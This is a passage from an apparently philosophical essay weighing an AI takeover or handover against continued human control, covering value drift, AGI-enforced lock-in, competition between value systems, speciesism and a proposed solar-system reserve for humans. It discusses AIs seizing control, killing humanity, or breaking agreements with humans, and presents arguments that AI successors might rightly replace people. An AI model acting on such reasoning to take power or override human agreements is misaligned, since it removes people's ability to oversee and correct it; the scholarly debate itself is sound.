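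The two futures could differ a great deal if some kinds of AI are conscious and others are not. In the comments on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), one commenter argued that a world of many unaligned AIs could be wonderful if they were conscious but would be dead if they were not. People who kept control could try to find out which designs were conscious and choose accordingly. But another participant wanted to make early AI systems less likely to be conscious, for safety. If everyone did this and later builders copied the design, careful alignment work could produce a less conscious civilisation than careless work would.

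If the AIs that serve humans are conscious, the human future may also be much worse than it looks. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned systems threaten humanity. *The stakes of AI moral status* adds that AIs could quickly come to do most of our civilisation's thinking if hardware and deployment grow fast enough. A civilisation that kept that many unwilling servants could have negative value, however well its human members lived. Mistaking machines that feel nothing for conscious beings would also do serious harm, and the worst result would be leaving the universe to them in the belief that they were happy.

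An unaligned civilisation could contain great suffering too. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and a system indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt it if that made them more useful. Humans have some empathy to restrain them, though it has done little to limit factory farming. A commenter on Barnett's essay thought that intelligent workers might not need pain but could still find fear and stress useful. If so, the AIs' working lives could matter more than anything they consumed, because they would probably spend most of their time working.

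A future without feeling could even be worse than extinction. If other civilisations would eventually have settled our part of the universe, an unfeeling AI that expanded through it would take resources they could have used, whereas an asteroid that destroyed humanity would leave those resources to them.

### How much is at stake in the choice

The critic who argued that takeover would favour ruthless AIs also estimated how much value would be lost. If human control of the universe is worth 100%, control by aliens might be worth 50–90%, and control by AIs that had taken over might be worth 10–30%. The critic had little confidence in these figures, which aren't based on data. They don't depend on loyalty to the human species, since in the critic's ideal future hardly any resources would go to running literal humans. A trillionth of the total would be enough to let everyone alive keep living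 for as long as they liked.

Barnett found it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs that had learned from human writing. The critic replied partly that aliens would have evolved in much the same position as us, so we should be willing to trade places with them. That argument is about fairness between civilisations and doesn't show that aliens would want what we want. The critic's stronger point is that the 10–30% figure covers only AIs that had seized control.

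The table shows how much such estimates affect the case for delay if waiting cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 25% (roughly the critic's estimate) to 20% and humans otherwise keep control. The last two columns give the longest wait that this reduction could justify for someone who cares only about the long-run total.

| Value of a takeover future, with human control at 100% | Longest wait at a 0.1% yearly hazard | Longest wait at a 1% yearly hazard |
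|---|---|---|
| −50% (great suffering) | 113 years | 11 years |
| 0% | 65 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 56 years | 6 years |
| 30% | 42 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100% | No wait | No wait |

The exact figure makes little difference within the critic's range. Most of the reason to wait disappears only if the two futures are nearly equal in value, as Barnett thinks they may be. An AI future worth half as much as a human one could still justify waiting 28 years at the lower hazard to cut the risk by five percentage points.

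In a related exchange, Barnett gave rough figures, which he said he hadn't thought about much. He put the value of aligned AI at 100% if built tomorrow and 50% if built in a century, compared with 15% and 25% for unaligned AI. A century of delay halves the value of aligned AI because, unlike a total utilitarian, he cares especially about people alive now and their communities, most of which would be gone by then. His figures still put unaligned AI far below aligned AI. By these figures, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it guaranteed alignment and the chance of alignment today were below about 41%.

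## Whether values last: drift across generations

These estimates assume that the values of those in charge at the start of each future will last. The third premise in the case for waiting makes the same assumption about an AI that takes over decisions at handover. Many people who oppose any handover assume it about humans, expecting human control to keep the future close to human values. The assumption fails for both AI and humans if there is enough value drift, meaning unchosen change in the values of those in charge.

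### Descendants who differ from us

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of descendants who differ from them. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that our descendants would be "unaligned" even if nobody built advanced AI. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as 500 years do now. People might then live alongside descendants who had more power than they did and shared few of their values.

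Hanson compares this with the scenario in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. In his view, that AI differs from ordinary descendants mainly in what it is made of, how fast it changes, and how likely it is to respect the property of obsolete people. He doubts that the material matters much and finds the speed implausible. A commenter replied that he had failed to highlight another difference, that all humans die. Hanson does ask readers how sure they are that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill the generations before them. Working-age adults could already rob the old, and in many countries they pay for old people's pensions instead, but that restraint developed while values changed slowly.

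Hanson went further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems a tendency to value friendship, art, law and liberty so that they can share our world, and Hanson expects those systems to pass these traits on to the AIs they build. He imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber and perhaps kill those who stayed. He considers this a mistake, because nobody lives in space yet and the people who go there will be our descendants.

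The analogy assumes that AIs will inherit our values, which is the point in dispute. People who leave Earth keep their human brains and upbringing, whereas AIs have only what their training instils. Hanson also argues that natural selection favours instincts that protect our descendants, however much they differ from us. But selection would equally favour descendants who had lost everything except the urge to multiply, and few people would want that. His two essays are also in some tension, because if culture changes fast enough to make our grandchildren strangers, the cultural traits that AIs inherit from us may not last long either.

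### People alive now and humanity over time

Barnett compares an AI takeover to one generation replacing another. To support the comparison, he distinguishes "shumanity", everyone alive today, from "humanity", everyone who will ever live. If all of shumanity died, its particular values would be lost, but that will happen within about a century anyway. He isn't convinced that, from an impartial point of view, being succeeded by AIs would be much worse than being succeeded by later humans.

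His comparison covers who comes next but not how they take over. Generations normally replace each other gradually, and each raises the next before it dies. An AI takeover that killed everyone would cut billions of lives short.

One critic replied that children share our genes and culture, so their values follow ours much more closely than an AI's would. The critic agreed that it would be terrible if the next generation suddenly cared about almost nothing we care about, but thought this very unlikely with children and quite likely with AI. The critic also thought that people alive today have obligations to the generations just after them, and so have no right to trade away those generations' influence to AI systems. In reply, Barnett again pointed to the human data that companies use to train AI.

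The critic is probably right about the next generation. But a billion years would contain about 40 million human generations, and close resemblance between parents and children doesn't guarantee much over that many.

### Where slow drift leads

A toy model, which none of these writers uses, shows why. Suppose that some process, such as education or competition, pushes values towards a particular destination. Let *G* be the gap between today's values and that destination, and let *s* now stand for the share of the gap that remains after each generation. After *n* generations, the remaining gap is

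*G* × *s*ⁿ

With *s* = 0.9, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so parents would recognise most of their own values in their children. But after 50 generations, only about 0.5% of the gap remains. The table shows how much longer this takes when children resemble their parents more closely.

| Share of the gap left after one generation | Share left after 50 generations | Time until 0.5% is left, at 25 years a generation |
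|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Practically nothing | 190 years |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1,250 years |
| 0.99 | 61% | 13,000 years |
| 0.999 | 95% | 130,000 years |

Even 130,000 years is a tiny fraction of a billion years. AI systems might go through generations much faster than people do. If they designed their successors once a year, 50 generations would take 50 years.

Drift of this kind badly weakens the case for waiting. Suppose that waiting lets people choose a system that starts at 40% quality instead of 20%, but that either system would drift towards values worth 20%. With *s* = 0.9 and 25-year generations, the total advantage equals 20 extra percentage points for 250 years. Over a billion years, that raises the total value by one part in four million, which would justify waiting about two hours at a background hazard of 0.1% a year. If waiting instead raised the long-run quality from 20% to 21%,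 that gain would justify waiting nearly 50 years.

Where values end up matters far more than how closely the next generation's values resemble ours. If AI values drift too, the choice of the first AI system also matters less, except when it changes where those values end up.

The critic could therefore make a better reply, which is that human biology may affect where values end up as well as where they start, because it keeps drawing cultures back to things like love of children and the company of friends. AI systems wouldn't necessarily have the same pull. But this advantage of human control might disappear once people could design their children's minds.

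Values may also drift in no consistent direction. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson says that in the 1700s the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed little from within and faced harsh selection by poverty, war and famine. He thinks we now have something close to a single rich culture, with little variety, weak selection and great admiration for people who change it. He concludes that our culture moves in random or harmful directions, and gives low fertility as an example. If each generation took a step of equal size in a random direction, and nothing pulled values back, the typical distance from the start would grow only with the square root of the number of generations, reaching about ten steps after 100 generations and 1,000 after a million.

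### Lock-in or drift

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the objection that AI values would end up strange after a handover. Values would stay roughly the same over very long periods only if somebody locked them in, which would be as alarming as the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. Otherwise, the distant future will be strange whoever runs it, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Most people already accept something similar with their own successors. They expect to disagree with later generations but would oppose any attempt to freeze today's values.

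The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because values can change for very different reasons. A society may give up slavery because people come to see that it is wrong, or because the states that practise it lose their wars. Someone from an earlier century might endorse the first kind of change after hearing the reasons for it. The second kind is selection, which favours whatever values spread, whether or not there are good reasons for them. Bentham's Bulldog also expects unguided drift to favour the values that spread most efficiently, and proposes reflective AI as the remedy.

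Two futures can therefore be equally strange without being equally good. The dilemma is an answer to people who want the distant future to look familiar, but others can still object that an AI's values would change for worse reasons than ours or lead somewhere worse.

People could also lock in some values and leave the rest open. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this amounts to a compromise in which something like today's values govern nearby space while reflective AIs make the most important decisions elsewhere. People would still have to choose between lock-in and drift for those decisions.

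Instead of dividing the future by place or importance, a society could lock in a few prohibitions, such as a ban on slavery, along with rules for revising its views, and leave everything else to later argument. If an ancient Egyptian government had permanently banned only slavery, hardly anyone today would complain. But it would have been much more likely to make belief in the pharaoh's divinity permanent. People who choose what to lock in can make the same kind of mistake, so rules that keep errors correctable seem safer than any detailed theory of what is good.

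Waiting also exposes the choice of system to drift, because the people who finally choose won't be the people who decided to wait. *A model of value drift* describes a series of generations facing a single irreversible decision. Each generation can make the decision or leave it to the next, but they can't put it off forever. Later generations know more about the world, but their preferences have also changed.

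In a simple version of this set-up, the harm from a bad decision grows with the square of the error, and knowledge and preferences change independently. Today's generation, judging by its own preferences, should then pass the decision on only if each generation's learning removes more expected error than its drift adds. If learning removes four units per generation and drift adds one, waiting ten generations reduces expected error by 30 units, but if those numbers are swapped, today's generation should decide at once. Anyone who expects later preferences to be wiser would not count all of this drift as a loss.

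### What could make values last

People who doubt that anyone can improve the long-run future often say that the effects of present actions, apart from extinction, will fade. MacAskill rejects this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that a civilisation would probably survive an AI takeover, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run must believe that who is in charge makes a lasting difference. He sees no strong reason to accept this about humans and AIs while refusing to take any view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

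MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in from earlier work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. In everyday language, lock-in suggests a state that nobody can leave, but this definition also covers rulers who could change their values and never will. It covers values that include a procedure for their own revision too, so a locked-in future might still change a great deal.

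Values have always changed in the past, but a roulette ball also bounces around wildly before it settles into one slot. MacAskill thinks that values have kept changing partly because people die, can't determine what their children will value, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. AGI could remove these limits. He describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

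1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it the power to do so, for example by building military and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. Reload the original whenever there is doubt about whether later versions have changed.

The last step addresses the drift in the toy model by having each generation match the original instead of copying the one before, so small changes don't add up. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The ghosts could explain what they had intended, but they might have little useful to say about questions neither man had imagined. Many such questions would come up if a constitution lasted a million years, so even a perfect copy could leave a lot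 undecided.

Forethought's essay describes other routes to the same result. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design their citizens would not need to spy on them. Parents might have a similar effect without any dictator, by making sure their children shared the morality of the day. Moral progress could then stop, if it depends on new generations forming their own views. People might also alter themselves, as when a religious zealot chooses a faith that no evidence would shake. Such a preference would be hard to undo if it included the wish to keep it.

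Fewer surprises would also help values last. Once a civilisation had made nearly every possible discovery, new inventions would no longer upset its plans. A single dominant power would have no rivals to interfere with it, and if there were several powers, strong enough defences would stop them from interfering with each other.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Most of that reduction, he thinks, will come from something other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. On his estimate, the third premise is partly true. Much of what determines the quality of the future may be settled fairly soon, but about two-thirds of the variance would remain.

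He also thinks that human extinction might affect the long-term future less than people assume, because others could replace us. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. With both chances at 50%, there is a 75% chance that somebody replaces us. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace us. For a total utilitarian, a 0.1% yearly risk of this kind of extinction would then count as 0.025%, and a given gain in quality would justify waiting four times as long.

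### Whether competition would keep changing them

Values may also change because some help their holders outcompete others, which could lead to a future that nobody chose. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses whether the agricultural revolution was an early example, and whether competition between digital minds or a rush into space could be a later one.

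In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes whether human workers can compete from whether human values can. He is confident that AI will eventually do almost any job more efficiently than people. But AI systems could work for human values, much as a security guard can protect someone else's children, so those values might remain competitive even if no human did.

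Whether good values last depends heavily on what Carlsmith, following Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that good values are not an inherent disadvantage in competition, because those who hold them can copy any strategy that works for others. A utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way, and differ only at the end by using them to create happy minds. If the assumption holds, competition by itself doesn't eliminate good values.

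Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is a "locust-like" system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would make no sense to a utilitarian or a paperclip maker who wanted to use the galaxy for something. Small advantages can be decisive if they compound. If two groups start with equal resources and one grows 1% faster in every period, the faster group holds about 73% of the total after 100 periods and more than 99% after 500.

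Good values could also lose out in competition because they forbid lying and stealing, or because they require someone to protect frail biological humans. A system indifferent to value drift might have an advantage because it can skip checking its successors' values, and so redesign itself faster and copy itself more freely. On the other hand, systems that copy themselves faithfully leave more successors like themselves. Competition might therefore favour values that are fairly but not perfectly stable. MacAskill's method of checking every version against an original seems safest under a single dominant power, since rivals who skipped the checks could otherwise pull ahead.

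Agreements can prevent some of this. If everyone racing to settle space would rather go slower and waste less, they all have a reason to make a deal. But a locust-like system has nothing to gain from slowing down, so the others would have to stop such systems from arising or growing powerful. That might mean limits on reproduction, settlement, weapons or new technology. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would need a lot of this control. A power strong enough to provide it could also lock in bad values.

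Hanson objects to having any central power limit competition between values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet any. Even if Hanson is right, a billion years of poor values would be long enough to support the argument for waiting.

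A competitive future might not be as bleak as the word "locust" suggests. Carlsmith notes that locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that any mind able to model itself might be conscious. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that human values came from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short. If so, more competition might produce values we would recognise.

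A comment in *When does competition lead to recognisable values* replies that an AI with enough strategic skill could cooperate whenever that benefited it without caring about anyone, and could work out when to explore without being curious. This seems the stronger argument. Our ancestors may have needed real friendship because they couldn't calculate the benefits of every favour, and AIs that calculate much better might not need it.

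### How likely lasting values need to be

Waiting can be justified even without confidence that values will last. Suppose the values in charge at handover have some probability of lasting, and that otherwise they disappear completely and the future has 20% quality. Suppose also that waiting raises the quality of the handover from 20% to 40%. The table gives the longest wait this gain could justify for someone who cares only about the long-run total.

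| Chance that the values last | Gain in expected quality | Longest wait at a 0.1% yearly hazard | Longest wait at a 1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 693 years | 69 years |
| 30% | 30% | 262 years | 26 years |
| 10% | 10% | 95 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 1% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 year | 5 weeks |

At the lower hazard, even a 1% chance that the first values last would justify waiting a decade, if the wait doubled the quality of the choice. The justified wait would be shorter if drift tended to lead to good values. If the future reached 60% quality whenever the first values did not last, a 10% chance of their lasting would justify waiting about 35 years instead of 95.

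The chance that values last also depends on the kind of handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handover should include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. If that worked, a poor first choice would do less lasting damage and people would have less reason to wait. But the AI systems in charge would have to give up power when asked, and nobody could be sure they would until humans tried to take it back.

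## Whether human presence adds value

People can take back control from AI systems only if there are still people, so a reversible handover has to keep humanity alive. Many people also want humanity to survive for its own sake. Four claims are easy to confuse here:

- Humans should survive.
- Humans should hold power.
- A future is better for containing humans.
- Humans are useful as a check on AI.

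People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Most people want giant pandas to survive without wanting them to hold power. Someone might think it wrong to let humanity die out, but see no reason to prefer a distant galaxy full of humans to one full of other happy beings. The claims about survival, power and presence are about what is valuable in itself. If humans mattered only as a check on AI, there would be no reason to keep them once a better check existed.

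### Reasons to keep humanity going

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2020) compares two reasons to prevent human extinction. The first is that more happy lives would be lived, and happy AIs could serve that purpose as well as humans. The second is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. Happy AIs wouldn't do that, but sustaining humanity doesn't require as many humans as possible, since one billion could presumably do it as well as a trillion.

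The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people should be reluctant to destroy a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something a little better. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Frick for the view that humanity itself is something to conserve in this way. That would give humanity a claim that a species nobody has created yet doesn't have. The claim has limits, though, because most people would give up even a great painting to save a life.

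In *Death and the Afterlife*, published in Boston Review, Samuel Scheffler imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He expects that many of this person's projects would come to seem pointless. He argues that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one sense, because the prospect of humanity's imminent end would do more to undermine our ability to value other things than the prospect of our own deaths.

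Scheffler's argument may not require our successors to be human. A researcher seeking a cancer cure needs future human patients, but a mathematician might be content with AI readers. If people saw AIs as continuing their work, being replaced by them might not feel like the end of the world.

Some people oppose replacement out of attachment to humanity, without claiming that humans are objectively better. They love their relatives more than strangers with similar qualities, and feel the same way about their species. They could accept slow change in which each generation welcomes the next, but they wouldn't let kinder, cleverer beings take their family's place. One reply is that people don't endorse all their instincts. The urge to hurt rivals is also natural, and most people try to suppress it. Another reply is that people can love children who don't share their genes, so they might come to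 love AIs.

Attachment explains why people may refuse to step aside, but it doesn't show that the universe is better with humans in it. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial in this way, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

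Humanity might also end without anyone forcing it to. If parents could choose children who were very unlikely to suffer, they might come to see having an ordinary child as cruel. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what counts as extinction depends partly on what we value about humans. Heavily altered descendants might count as humanity's survival if we value human relationships and ways of thinking, but might not if we value human bodies.

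### The case for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can create artificial beings that would live much better lives and use resources more efficiently. He wants this to happen without force or suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for our species to do but leaves open whether it is a duty, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children.

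His argument has four steps:

1. It is wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves, as when people profit from activities that warm the climate. This is true even if our choice also changes who will be born.
2. If it is wrong to impose that harm, then we should also provide great benefits to future generations when the cost to us is small.
3. Human lives are far from the best possible, because people age, fall ill and treat each other cruelly. Designers could leave these flaws out of artificial minds.
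4. Land, energy and materials are limited, so keeping a large human population means creating fewer of the beings who would have better lives.

The second step is the most disputable, since many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply to the far future. Our choices affect which people will exist, so we usually can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a population with better lives and a different population with worse ones. He thinks a duty to avoid the worse choice is therefore practically the same as a duty to make the better one.

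One objection to replacement is that human imperfections give our lives depth. Shiller answers that we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate financial security later. If some imperfections improve a life, designers could include only those. Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks that designing new minds would probably be easier than repairing human bodies, which didn't evolve to be easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space.

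A third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be far more varied, and he would allow a token number of humans to survive in small communities. His argument concerns competition for the Earth's resources, but there are about 10²² stars within reach. If humans kept only one star system, the artificial beings would lose almost nothing, so the fourth step gives hardly any reason for complete extinction.

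The last generation may also lose more than Shiller assumes. He says they needn't despair, because they would have each other's company and that of their artificial children. But if Scheffler is right, people who saw no future for humanity could lose much of what made their lives worthwhile, and benefiting later beings would then require more than a small sacrifice. Shiller could reply that this depends on attitudes, which may change once people have artificial children. Cohen's view allows a different objection. Shiller looks for some valuable quality in humans that designers couldn't reproduce, but someone who wants to keep a particular thing wants that thing, not another with the same qualities.

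*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (Torres, 2025) divides views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a peaceful and voluntary end needn't be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is an extra loss, although good artificial successors might make up for it. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humans were gone. An AI that killed everyone would do something terrible on all but the most extreme of these views, so Shiller's argument does not justify a takeover.

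Bentham's Bulldog borrows the labels "worthy successor" and "eternal hominid kingdom" from Dan Faggella, and prefers the successor. A worthy successor could make the most important decisions while humans went on living nearby, so this preference doesn't require human extinction.

### Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

The New York Times reported that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against future digital life. Peter Singer popularised the idea of speciesism in 1975. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he credited the term to Richard Ryder and defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The charge is that favouring humans merely because they are human is no better than favouring men or white people.

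The philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He agrees with critics that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because he thinks nothing is important to the universe. Things can matter only from somebody's point of view, and from ours humans matter a great deal. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to save them without first asking how intelligent they are.

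Williams also argues that this attitude differs from racism and sexism. When racists and sexists had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. Most people who favour humans don't rely on any such claim. If critics say that self-awareness or rationality should count instead, Williams asks why those qualities matter. If they answer that we value them, he replies that we value human beings too.

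That reply shows that species loyalty is coherent, but not that it is justified. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a critical outline of the essay, points out that people can reject human privilege from a human point of view without claiming to speak for the universe. They still have to decide which group loyalties are acceptable. The philosopher Julian Savulescu adds that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how prejudices like racism have actually worked, and that he admitted this difference didn't prove the human prejudice justified.

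Savulescu imagines people discovering that half of their neighbours have always been based on silicon, not carbon. He expects that few people would care, and concludes that species membership is arbitrary and isn't what matters. But Grau thinks people would still call their neighbours human, because the everyday idea of a human being has never depended on chemistry or genes. This supports Williams, but it also makes being human a less useful criterion for excluding AI. A digital mind that had grown up in a family and lived a recognisably human life might count as human, though a system that had only read our books probably wouldn't.

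Williams also doubts the impartial standard that his opponents use. Many of them judge actions by what an ideal observer would want, someone who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. He thinks an observer who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer replies that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. Grau thinks this might be little consolation to anyone who felt so much pain. But what an observer could bear is weak evidence about what is best. Surgery wouldn't be wrong just because a surgeon who felt every patient's pain couldn't operate.

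The strongest part of Williams's case is a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They decide that strong loyalty to one's own species is destabilising and propose to remove it painlessly, along with some of our culture. People who reject species loyalty on principle seem to have no good reason to resist. If the aliens then decided that this part of the universe would be better without us, the same people might have to agree. Reflective AIs could put humanity in a similar position, and many people would surely want to resist even if they couldn't find a flaw in the reasoning.

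But this doesn't show that a future is better for containing humans. Williams denies that there is any neutral standpoint from which it could be better. If he is right, people may defend humanity as they would defend their families or their culture, but they can't add human survival to an impartial measure of a future's quality. His argument supports keeping humans alive and in charge of their own affairs more strongly than it supports putting them in charge of everything.

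Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, oppose an AI takeover without giving humans any special status. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds of every kind and think people should build superintelligence someday. They are answering people like the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. They think the killing would be a tragedy in itself, and they also expect that an AI people built in a hurry would care nothing for variety or feeling and would use its power to stop any other kind of civilisation from developing. Their reply avoids the charge of speciesism but depends on this forecast. If a successor were conscious, generous and tolerant, they would still object to killing people, but not to a future in which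 most minds weren't human.

### How much presence could count for

The importance of human presence for the timing of a handover depends on how its value combines with the value of everything else. The numbers below are an illustration and don't come from any of these philosophers. Suppose that the best use of all reachable resources is worth 100 points. An AI civilisation would achieve 80 points if its own lives and works counted in full, whereas humans who spread through space and stayed in charge would achieve 20. Consider three views about what human presence adds:

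- **A fixed amount.** If humans exist anywhere, the future gains 5 points.
- **A condition on the whole.** If humans die out, everything else is worth only a tenth as much.
- **A condition on each place.** Whatever happens in a region of space is worth only a tenth as much if no humans live there.

| View of human presence | AIs everywhere, no humans | Humans keep one star system, AIs use the rest | Humans everywhere and in charge |
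|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | 80 | 85 | 25 |
| A condition on the whole | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| A condition on each place | 8 | 8 | 20 |

If human presence adds a fixed amount of value, humans can secure it with one star in 10²², so it has little bearing on when to hand over. It does make waiting slightly less attractive. If presence adds 5 points and waiting doubles the quality of the AI civilisation from 20 to 40 points, the total rises only from 25 to 45. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that would justify waiting up to 588 years, compared with 693 if presence added nothing.

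Human presence matters more if the AIs might not leave humans alone. Suppose an AI civilisation worth 80 points would have a 20% chance of wiping out humans if it took charge today, and waiting would cut this to 10%. If human presence adds 5 points, waiting raises the expected total only from 84 to 84.5, which would justify a wait of up to about six years at the same hazard. If the civilisation would instead lose nine-tenths of its 80 points without humans, waiting raises the expected total from 65.6 to 72.8, which would justify a wait of up to about 104 years.

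If every region needs humans in it to reach its full value, no improvement in AI quality can make up for their absence. Even a perfect AI civilisation would score 10 points in the regions without humans, half of what humans would achieve by settling them. But Frick's and Cohen's reasons for keeping humanity in existence don't support this view, because people in one star system could do that. Anyone who holds the view would have to explain why happy, wise minds in a distant galaxy lose most of their value when no human lives among them.

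### A solar system for humans

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that would give people complete control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, with reflective AIs in charge of the rest. Most people care mainly about what happens near Earth. Distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach, so people who care little about the far future would give up little they wanted. Williams considered a similar arrangement in which humans and aliens who were too different to live together could agree not to attack each other and live far apart.

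The human share could be far larger without taking much from the AIs. If people kept everything within a billion light years, they would have only about one part in 4,500 of the region that Ord thinks we can affect. But although the solar system is a tiny share of what AIs might eventually use, it is nearly everything they could use at the start. An AI trying to settle space quickly might want the planets for building material and the Sun for power. Leaving them alone might slow its departure, though a short delay would put very few galaxies out of its reach.

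Nobody outside the agreement could enforce it. Humans could insist on terms while they still held power, but afterwards AIs with most of the universe's resources could ignore those terms. The chance of a breach would also need to be very small. With a one-in-a-million chance each year, the human reserve would last a million years on average, a thousandth of a billion-year future. For the reserve to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the yearly chance of a breach would have to be about one in 10 billion.

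The best protection is probably that an AI would give up so little by keeping the agreement. An AI that cared about humans even slightly would have little reason to break it. People could also divide space among several AI systems that would defend the arrangement against each other, but they would have to prevent those systems from joining together. An unaligned AI that didn't care about humans at all would have no reason to spare them once they could no longer threaten it. A partition therefore doesn't protect people from a bad successor, though it does reduce what they lose by trusting a good one.

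AIs with excellent values might break the agreement for moral reasons. By Bostrom's estimates, a computer powered by one star could run about 10²⁵ human-like minds, more than a quadrillion times the present human population. If people in the solar system kept minds like these in misery, a morally serious AI might feel obliged to intervene. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people in a human region could make serious moral errors but thinks the region would still be worthwhile. Complete human control would leave the victims unprotected, but allowing AIs to rescue them would give the AIs an excuse to take back the solar system. An agreement could ban a short list of acts, such as torture, and let both sides inspect.

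Humans could also be horrified by what happens elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog concedes this and gives the example of AIs that conclude the best use of space is to create enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. If someone thinks each galaxy of such lives is even a thousandth as bad as a human solar system is good, 20 billion of those galaxies would outweigh the solar system 20 million times over. Giving humans more land wouldn't help, just as people who object to cruelty to animals wouldn't be satisfied by a promise that it will happen only in another country.

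One reply is that people have reason to accept whatever they would want if they knew more and reflected better. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to having reason to refuse a drink that you don't know is poisoned. But someone who learns about the poison still wants to stay alive, as they did before. Moral reflection might change what a person wants most, and it is less obvious that our present selves should defer to that change. A moral realist may be willing to defer, at least if the AIs are good at finding moral truths. Someone who thinks value comes from human attitudes has less reason to accept a result that most humans find appalling.

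A ban on the uses of space that people find most horrifying would help, but people on Earth couldn't check whether the AIs were obeying it. They wouldn't see what happened in a galaxy a billion light years away until at least a billion years later. So they would have to decide what to ban, and find AIs they could trust to obey, before letting anyone leave.

### Who gets a say

A handover would take away most people's share in public decisions, but not necessarily their control over their own lives. Most people already have almost no influence over what their state does, yet they can choose their friends, work and beliefs. Under wise AI rulers they might have more of this freedom than they do today. The remaining question is whether a share in public decisions matters in itself or only because it tends to produce better government.

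Bentham's Bulldog thinks the value of human presence could plausibly be only instrumental. We elect representatives instead of voting on every law, we don't let children vote, and we don't ask people who know nothing about medicine to choose which cancer treatments to develop. These comparisons don't settle the matter, because voters can remove their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment. A permanent handover might offer humans nothing comparable.

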